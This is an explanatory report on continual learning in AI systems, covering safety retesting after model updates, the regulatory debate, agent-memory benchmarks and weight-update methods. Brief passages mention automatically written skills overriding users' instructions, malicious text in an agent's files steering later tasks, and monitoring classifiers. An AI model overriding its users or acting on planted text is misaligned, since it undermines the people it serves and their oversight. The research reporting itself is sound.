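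Repeating the safety work after every update would be expensive. Chan says that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that the training that gives models their desired behaviour is a massive part of building them. Cursor tests every update, but mainly to check whether Composer has become worse at its job. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involves experts who probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests. If a model were tested often, it could also end up learning from the tests. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi told an audience at Davos that students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin".

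Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources. Small classifiers can monitor a model while people use it, and those that read its internal activity perform about as well as full language models with a fraction of the compute. Another method, metamorphic testing, lets testers check a model without knowing the right answer. They change the input in a way that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan says these methods haven't yet been applied to continual learning and are probably not sufficient.

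The Oxford post proposes retesting a model once it has drifted a set amount from its tested state, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests confining learning to one part of the model and keeping the safety behaviour in another. Researchers might check after each update whether the internal features behind refusals are intact, though the tools for this don't exist yet. Human approval is a simpler safeguard. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers in one experiment on self-editing models request it for every model made this way.

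Keeping a model's values intact while it learns is a problem of remembering, so a good enough method of continual learning might solve it too. Chan asks whether existing techniques such as elastic weight consolidation could protect a core of values while the rest of the model adapts. But Patel says he knows of little research on how to guarantee that a model will resist manipulation, or keep its character, through constant updates. Preserving a skill on average is also easier than guaranteeing that a model always refuses when it should.

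### Should lawmakers wait?

Many existing and proposed rules assume that a model is finished when its developer releases it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A model could gain dangerous abilities during use and still stay below such a threshold. If users' copies diverged, regulators would also have at least as many models to oversee as there are users.

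Responsibility would become harder to assign if deployed models kept learning. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The agent caused the change but is the least able to understand or prevent it. Regulators could monitor every copy, but that would intrude on users' privacy.

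Patel concludes in his August essay that locking in safety rules now would be a mistake. He expects training and deployment to merge, so a law built around a test between them would become outdated and perhaps counterproductive. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

Others start from the same prospect and reach a different conclusion. Wilf-Townsend argues that lawmakers should account for continual learning in the rules they write today, because the assumption that "the technology will never get that good" has served them badly. The Oxford post recommends certification that continues after release, with set conditions for retesting. Both appeared before Patel's essay, so neither responds to it directly, but they show that a law can allow for models that change.

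Delay also has drawbacks. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, describes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests and for legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail them. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act and that AI could change enormously in that time. The power to reverse a release would still be useful if a model became dangerous later.

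According to Mowshowitz in *AI #167*, by May 2026 the White House wanted advance access to new models and the power to veto releases, and had already blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, quotes a proposal by the head of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory, and companies would work with the body on serious flaws found after release. By November California was implementing SB 53, passed a year earlier, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

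Patel's argument is strongest against a law that relies on a single test before release. It is much weaker against regulation in general, because the inspections he proposes would themselves need rules, and probably legal powers to enter companies and examine their models. Release tests also suit the models people use today. The Oxford post takes the problem very seriously but still describes continual learning at scale as fairly distant for the leading models.

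Some proposals don't depend on the release date. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a requirement that companies evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors. He is cautious about new regulation but finds this requirement more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. He still asks who would set the criteria and judge whether a model had met them.

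Patel's essay also suggests that companies would feel pressure to release their strongest models earlier if models improved mainly through use. He says Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models had been learning this way, a competitor with a weaker model would have had those four months to learn from its customers and catch up. Every company would lose a month of learning from use under a compulsory 30-day review, but only the companies that took part would lose it under a voluntary one.

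## Do long contexts, notes and stored skills let agents improve with experience?

Agents with frozen weights can improve with experience, but so far the improvement has mostly been modest, and it depends heavily on what the software around the model keeps. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agent systems on sequences of related tasks. The best closed about a quarter of the gap between its score without experience and the maximum. Agents do better when someone corrects their mistakes and the same kind of job comes up again.

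### In-context learning since GPT-3

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that the language model GPT-3 could do a new task, such as translating words, from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Pre-training had taught it to predict text from the text before it, so the examples affected its predictions.

In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights. A model can work on a law firm's contracts in the morning and a hospital's staff rota in the afternoon without either job overwriting what the other needs. It can also learn very quickly, since a single correction may change its behaviour for the rest of a session. But it loses what it learned when the text is no longer in its context. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, developers began to extend in-context learning in 2023 with agents that saved lessons and skills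 to reuse on later tasks.

The context window is limited, so the software has to decide what the model will see again, and each way of deciding loses something.

### What each method keeps and loses

The simplest method is to put the complete record of earlier tasks, including the agent's actions and the feedback it received, in front of each new task. Nothing is lost until the record outgrows the context window, when the software usually drops the oldest part. But a longer record takes more computation to process, and the model may not use everything in the window well. Asawa and colleagues found that models relied too much on recent tasks and gave too little weight to older ones that still mattered.

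Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact long conversations, replacing the earlier parts with a summary. The summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave. Losses can also build up when an agent summarises its own summaries. If each round kept 90% of the details, about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

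A retrieval system stores short statements outside the context window and searches them when the agent needs them. Mem0, one of the systems in Continual Learning Bench, extracts memories at every step and adds the ten most relevant to the model's context at the next. The store can grow very large, but any detail that Mem0 fails to extract is lost, and the model can't use a detail that the search misses. For example, an agent handling a refund may never search for a note about invoices, even if the note explains why the refund is wrong.

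Other systems let the model edit its own notes. In the simplest version, the model rewrites a notepad at each step and reads it at the start of the next. ACE, also in Continual Learning Bench, updates a playbook of advice after every task. A few lines can sum up dozens of cases, which saves space, but the evidence behind each line is gone, so the model can't easily check how many cases support a rule.

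A skill file holds a procedure or program for a recurring job, such as closing a firm's monthly accounts. The agent can leave it unopened until that job comes up, which keeps the context short. But the file may omit the conditions under which the procedure worked, and it goes out of date when the software or the firm's rules change.

### Six months at work as text

A person who takes in 150 words a minute for 8 hours hears or reads 72,000 words a day. Over 125 working days, about six months, this comes to 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word on average. A context window of one million tokens, a size that several AI companies have offered, would hold about ten of those working days. A window of ten million tokens would still not hold all six months.

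The estimate could be too high, because nobody listens or reads for eight hours without a break, or too low, because it leaves out images, tone of voice and everything a person sees on a screen. Agents can get through text much faster than people. In one run of *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code with Anthropic's model Opus 5 processed 381 million tokens in about 33 hours of work, though this total presumably counts text again each time the model re-read it.

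An employee doesn't remember six months of work word for word, so an agent might also need only a small part of its record. But it is hard to choose that part before anyone knows which details will matter.

### Separating learning from ability

A strong model can do well on a sequence of tasks without learning from them, so Asawa and colleagues built sequences whose tasks share a hidden structure that a model can't know from pre-training but can discover while doing them. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, lists 301 tasks in all.

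| Field | Tasks | What the agent does | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 | Resolves reported problems in one codebase | How the code is organised |
| Radio signals | 90 | Lists the occupied parts of a radio band | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Medicine | 20 | Estimates survival across clinical studies | How the studies define and code their data |
| Databases | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews | Where the data is and how it is written |
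| Poker | 120 | Plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy | The opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales | How each store's sales grow |

In the database sequence, the agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused. The designers gave the tables and columns unhelpful names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that has learned this can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through the 40 questions, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

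In the radio sequence, by contrast, the set of channels stays the same, but more of it becomes visible over time. Five wide channels dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones start to appear in the next 30, and all 13 become active in the last 30. Transmitters also fall silent for long periods, so a good agent keeps listing a channel that it heard earlier and can't hear now.

The researchers run each system with and without its earlier experience, and divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

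$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the maximum. Suppose a system scores 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.25. A system that went from 0.80 to 0.95 would also gain 0.15, but its normalised gain would be 0.75. The same improvement therefore counts for much more when a system starts near the maximum.

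A separate normalised score measures each system's overall performance. It uses the same kind of fraction, but the starting point for every system is GPT-5.4's score without experience. A negative score means that a system with experience did worse than GPT-5.4 did without any.

### Plain history against memory systems

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged most results over five runs. The table gives their figures in percent, alongside the somewhat different ones on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026. "Full history" means that the model keeps the whole record in its context window.

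| System | Model | Score, paper | Score, website | Gain, paper | Gain, website | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Full history | Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
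| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 13 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | −7.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15 |

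Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history works better than systems built to manage memory. The scores mostly support this. With GPT-5.4, full history scored higher than Mem0, the notepad and ACE, and ACE was the most expensive system. But Mem0's gain from experience matched that of full history in the paper and exceeded it on the website. Mem0 still scored lower because its score without experience was lower. The uncertainty is about 9 points either way for full history with GPT-5.4 and 6 for Mem0, so the test doesn't show which of the two gained more.

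The sequences are fairly short, with 12 to 120 tasks, which probably favours keeping the full history, because a record of a few dozen tasks fits in a context window much more easily than a record of six months. The researchers acknowledge that practitioners may care about longer periods than those tested. The study also didn't test any methods that change the model's weights.

Sonnet 4.6 with full history improved clearly on radio signals and on sales forecasts, where its score rose by the third task. It gained very little on software, poker or the clinical studies. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the headroom on sales and 43.6% on databases, more than any full-history system. The specialists had judged the structure of the clinical studies learnable, but no system learned it, and the models seemed to follow misleading correlations in the data.

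Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. The researchers also examined the first task after each change separately from the tasks that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most benefit across a change, while full history and Claude Code adapted faster afterwards. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing.

### Games with rules that nobody has seen

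In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared memory methods on newer models. They wrote 20 text games with new rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and the researchers ran each series three times. The table shows two models' average scores over all attempts, on a common scale, according to what they carried from one attempt to the next.

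| What the agent carries forward | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Complete record of earlier attempts | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| A guiding prompt and small program, revised after each attempt (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| Written lessons from each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| A bank of general reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Workflows from successful attempts only (AWM) | 37.0 | 37.8 |

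With the complete record, Kimi K3 gained 16.1 points and Opus 5 gained 11.6. For Kimi K3, the record matched or beat every method that distilled experience into rules, but for Opus 5 two of those methods did slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of raw records to the evidence they preserve. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one EvoTest agent saw a single combination fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have noticed that only one failure supported the rule. The workflows from successful attempts did little for Opus 5, possibly because they leave out the information in failed attempts.

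The surrounding software also made a large difference. Opus 5 averaged 62.3 in Claude Code but 53.8 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that lets the model decide when to review old feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.8 in Codex and 41.1 in OpenCode. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in the software their developers trained them with.

Ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the same rule. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when the situation stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Some weaker systems kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

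Agents also stopped exploring too early. After several failures, one Opus 5 agent concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept making the ones it knew. Another knew which rooms at a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but it assigned them without planning ahead and left a later guest without a safe room. On the next attempt, it held some rooms back.

### Working out a lesson or receiving one

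Models use a lesson far better when someone else has worked it out for them than when they must work it out themselves. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AHABENCH* with mathematical computing problems. An agent attempts one problem, receives help, and then gets a new problem that needs the same computation with different inputs. The help is either the correct answer with an explanation and working code, or the answer alone.

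Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, and DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking solved 90% and 0%. An agent that has the code only needs to adapt it, while one that has only the answer must find the method, write a program and finish in time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether solving puzzles makes an agent better at solving puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent reads an incomplete story and can ask up to 20 questions to discover the hidden explanation. It works through seven stories, with shorter hints each time and none for the last. The researchers compare its score out of 100 on the last story with the same model's score on that story when it hasn't worked through the first six.

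With experience, Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1, the only one of five models whose improvement clearly exceeded chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 3.8 points lower with experience, though many of its runs gave no usable result. Qwen scored about 86 on the first two stories, where it had long hints, so the hints helped much more than the six solved stories did.

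Feedback at work often gives an outcome without an explanation. Tablan and colleagues measured how much feedback helps with and without an explanation in a simulated bank. An agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents, and succeeds only if it leaves the bank's database in the right state. It attempts each of 97 tasks four times, with all the other tasks in between. After each attempt, the agent writes rules of the form "when this happens, do that" to a memory it can search later.

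Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory. With it, the success rate rose to 10.3% when the model was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% without the memory to 39.7% with the memory and corrections. The number of tasks it completed rose from 26 on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth, while the number completed without the memory stayed about the same.

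The memory also worked for a model that hadn't written it. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read the rules written by Sonnet 5, well above its rate with its own rules. Sonnet 5's success rate also rose, to 31.4%, when it read Mistral's rules. A company could therefore switch models and still keep some of what its agents had learned.

These are among the best results for notes, but the setting suits them. The feedback is always right, unlike feedback from real customers, and the same 97 tasks repeat. By the time an agent first tried a late task, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet its first attempts succeeded no more often than those of an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can learn a recurring job, but little evidence that what they learn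 helps with new ones. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, although they have released their software and data.

### Longer work

*Continual Learning Exam* sets tasks closer to a professional's working week. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains an older processor design. It lists the fixes in the current version, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a fix, helps with a security review and then writes a notice for customers about known faults. Simulated email, file storage and other applications keep the results of earlier actions.

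To pass a level, an agent must meet all of its criteria, which number about 27 on average. Some configurations failed at the first level, and any level an agent never reaches counts as failed. The best configuration, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels when it could submit each piece of work only once. With one chance to revise after feedback, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex improved from 27.8% to 33.2%. Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, compared with a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations.

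These figures measure the gain from feedback and a second try at the same task, not the gain from experience on earlier tasks. The researchers say that isolating the latter would require a comparison with an agent that starts each task afresh, which they did not run. The grading may also be less exact than the criteria suggest. A language model grades the work and agrees with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, about 58% of levels would contain at least one wrong judgement, although many of these would not change whether the level passed.

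Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did run the comparison. Their agents built forecasting and classification models in sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each by default. One version kept its conversation, files and results from task to task, while the other began each task with an empty workspace. The researchers scored the final solution and also how quickly the agent found good ones. If $r(t)$ is the best score the agent has reached by time $t$, and $B$ is the time allowed, then

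$$\text{search score}=\frac1B\int_0^B r(t)\,dt.$$

An agent that finds its only solution, worth 80 points, after 15 of the 30 minutes gets a search score of 40. If it had found that solution after 6 minutes, it would have scored 64.

| Model | Final score, fresh start | Change in search score | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
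| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents that had kept their work led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline their lead was 1.2. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution more quickly. This would matter to a company that pays for computing time, but it is a smaller achievement than becoming better at the work. Most of the figures come from a single pair of runs.

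AgentCL, a similar test by Shu and colleagues, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks, according to Qin and colleagues. It evaluates agents' memories and how well the agents combine what they have learned across tasks. Qin and colleagues also cite it for the point that keeping experience doesn't always help.

One AHABENCH test covers a much longer simulated period, a year in which an agent runs a vending business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and deals with refunds, phishing messages and broken machines. Before each decision it sees the state of the business and up to eight short summaries of recent events. Claude Opus 4.6 finished all five of its year-long runs with an average profit of $2,834, and GLM 5.1, an open Chinese model, made $2,884.

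Hy3 Preview, a model from Tencent, averaged a profit of $1,555 but completed only one of its five simulated years, because the simulation stops an agent that places no successful order for 20 days. Some agents kept a small business going for a simulated year with very short notes. But the researchers didn't vary how much of the past an agent could see, so it is unclear how much of the profit came from learning.

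### Skills that agents check and notes that decay

Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, report larger gains from KEEL, a system that checks what it stores. After each task, KEEL compares the agent's actions with the results of automatic tests. It turns actions that the tests support into skills, and failures into short lessons. KEEL treats each statement in a skill as a separate claim and tracks whether new evidence confirms or contradicts it. It hides contradicted claims from the agent but keeps them on record.

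The test of KEEL used 166 tasks in 20 groups of related tasks of increasing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.0% of tasks with no stored knowledge, 53.6% with the skill-writing method supplied with the test, and 65.7% with KEEL. KEEL and the supplied method had the same pass rate on the first task in each group, when there was nothing to remember. From the second to the eighth task, KEEL led the agent without stored knowledge by an average of 11.9 points across three models.

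Lessons from failures seem to help more than skills. The pass rate was 63.9% with lessons alone and 59.0% with skills alone. But KEEL raised the estimated cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80.

Without such checks, stored knowledge can get worse. Fan and colleagues cite research in which persistent memory corrupted useful knowledge even though the underlying experiences were correct, and in which automatically written skills introduced faults or overrode users' instructions. For example, rewriting the instructions from finance to biology, as described earlier, wiped out nearly all of the previous gain. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker kind of forecasting model.

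Agents can also learn a correct rule but fail to apply it consistently. In the simulated bank, Mistral Large learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone, but it was less consistent afterwards. After succeeding on a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections, compared with 88% with verdicts alone. Corrections also let it solve harder tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

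Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the records that led to it, so that the agent can revise the rule when new evidence arrives. KEEL does something similar. Keeping these records is practical because they take up storage rather than space in the context window, but a person or system still has to notice that a rule needs checking. Qin and colleagues add that malicious text that enters an agent's files during one task could influence many later ones.

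These tests are too short to show how well notes work after months of revision. Some researchers argue that no amount of note-taking can replace learning in the weights, but the evidence so far can't settle that, because a poor method of writing notes would produce much the same results as a limit that applies to all notes.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Very weak models seem to gain less, but the results otherwise conflict. With KEEL, Opus 4.6 improved by 21.7 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 17.5, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be less able to interpret the extra material, and these models may also write worse lessons. GPT-5.4 gained 4.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.0, much less than Opus 4.6, although it had done far better than Opus 4.6 without KEEL.

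By contrast, when models had their full history on Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 had a larger normalised gain than the more expensive Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash had a larger one than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Qin and colleagues' research tasks, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores from a fresh start, and they were the only agents whose average final scores fell with experience. A stronger model may already do most of what experience would have taught it, which leaves less room to improve.

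Which model appears to improve more can depend on the measure. Corrections in the simulated bank multiplied Mistral Large's success rate by 2.6 and Sonnet 5's by 1.6. But Sonnet 5 gained more percentage points, 14.9 against 10.6, and closed more of the gap to a 100% success rate, about 20% against 11%.

Li and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing eleven models on games in the same software. They measured improvement as an agent's average score in its last few attempts minus its average in its first few. GPT-5 Mini, the weakest, improved by 9.2 points, Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0 and GPT-6 Astra by 23.8. Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, by 25.2, though its average score was lower than that of Opus 5.5 or Astra. Opus 5.5 improved only 1.7 points more than Opus 5 had, but its average score was 7.2 points higher, so most of the advance between those generations was in how well the model played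 overall.

### How agents compare with people

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game and gave them the same text interface. They selected the best players in each game by their highest score.

| Player | Highest score | Average score | Late attempts minus early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
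| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |

The best students reached higher peaks than any agent, but the comparison favours them, because it takes the best of more than twenty people in each game while averaging each agent over three series. The strongest agents had higher peaks than the top five students as a group, so they must have beaten the average student. They also scored higher over all attempts and improved at least as much as the best students.

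Students varied their actions more than agents did from one attempt to the next. After a poor attempt, students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The best students did better than Opus 5.5 in games that depended on finding a new strategy, but Opus 5.5 did better in games that required long sequences of exact steps or careful calculation. In one such game, some students tested less or stopped testing in later attempts, perhaps because it took too much effort.

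Learning a new job is very different from making a few attempts at a text game, and there is less evidence about professional work. Snorkel AI says it is still developing human baselines for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench. Until it publishes them, it is unclear whether capturing a quarter of the headroom is much worse than a new analyst would do on the same twelve sales forecasts.

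## Can a trained model's weights be updated without damage?

Researchers can now train a language model with a few billion weights on a new skill or batch of facts without much loss of its earlier skills and knowledge. They have mostly shown this for one update or a short series, far fewer than a deployed model would need over years of use. Replay, penalties on important weights, extra capacity and distillation all predate these models, and most methods of 2025 and 2026 adapt one of them. Some keep the model's answers close to those it gave before the update, and others confine the changes to weights that have little effect on its older knowledge.

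### Learning from its own attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by others, such as a human expert or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning does far less damage to old abilities than supervised fine-tuning does.

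The experimenters trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion weights, on maths problems, chemistry questions, or requests that required calling a software tool. For imitation, they used worked answers from the model DeepSeek R1 for maths and from GPT-4o for chemistry. For reinforcement learning, the only feedback was whether the answer was right. They then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions.

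Training settings can favour either learning the new task or remembering old ones, so the experimenters trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best old-task scores at each level of skill on the new task. As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with imitation. In maths, even small gains from imitation came with a sharp drop.

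Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs and also teaches it from its failures. In experiments, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored the failures caused about as little forgetting as the full version. A form of imitation that learned from another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as plain imitation. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to be what protects old abilities.

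Larger models forgot as much as smaller ones when they learned by imitation. The tests used the chemistry questions and Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

### How far the outputs shift

The experimenters also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after training, measured on questions from the new task. It describes how far two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. If the original model gives answer $y$ a probability of $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained model gives it $\pi(y)$, then

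$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

averaged over the questions.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities might be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. After imitating an expert who always writes A, they might be 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Both trained models are right 90% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.04 for reinforcement learning and 0.67 for imitation. Imitation changes the model more because the model also learns the expert's preference for A, which doesn't improve its accuracy.

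Because the network was small, the experimenters could test the idea on about 500 versions per method. The network had learned to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and to recognise pictures of clothing. It answered the first task with a digit, and any even digit, such as 8, counted as correct for a picture of a 4. The experimenters then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

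KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total size of the weight changes accounted for 34%. Counting changes to important weights more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation does, raised this to 58%. Changes in the network's internal activity accounted for just over half. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

The experimenters then tested whether a small shift protects old skills by training the network to imitate the correct labels that would shift it least. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a network that had been through reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Imitation is therefore harmful mainly when its examples are far from what the model would have produced.

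Reinforcement learning usually stays close to the original model because it can reward only answers that the model already gives sometimes. In the example, discarding C and keeping A and B in their original proportions gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the original when the divergence is measured in the opposite direction. A further proof that training converges to the closest solution depends on conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

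The rule comes from medium-sized models that learned one new task at a time, and the experimenters don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. Reinforcement learning also struggles to teach new facts. A model that has never read about an earthquake will almost never name the regions it struck, so there are almost no correct answers to reward.

### Turning demonstrations into practice

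Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from an expert's examples while still training on the model's own outputs. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, relies on in-context learning, and one model plays both teacher and student. The student answers a question $x$ without help. The teacher receives the same question together with an expert's demonstration $c$, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

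$$\mathcal L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, whose weights $\theta$ change, and $\pi$ is the teacher. In practice, the divergence in the opposite direction gave better results. The teacher used a running average of the student's recent weights.

On the tool-use task, the teacher, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights, solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with demonstrations. The perfect score is unsurprising, since each demonstration showed how to handle the question at hand. The more useful finding was that the teacher, even with demonstrations, still answered largely as the original model would. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations.

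The researchers then trained the 7-billion-weight model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation, it improved at each task and kept its performance on earlier ones, whereas with ordinary imitation, its performance on each task dropped once training on the next began.

They also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Some questions were directly about the articles, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

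| Method | All details correct (%) | Correct with no false statements (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Imitation of questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Frozen model given the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the articles alone taught the model very little, which matters because much of what an employee learns comes from documents rather than prepared questions. Self-distillation almost matched a frozen model that was always given the right article. A real retrieval system would probably score lower than that frozen model because it would sometimes fetch the wrong article.

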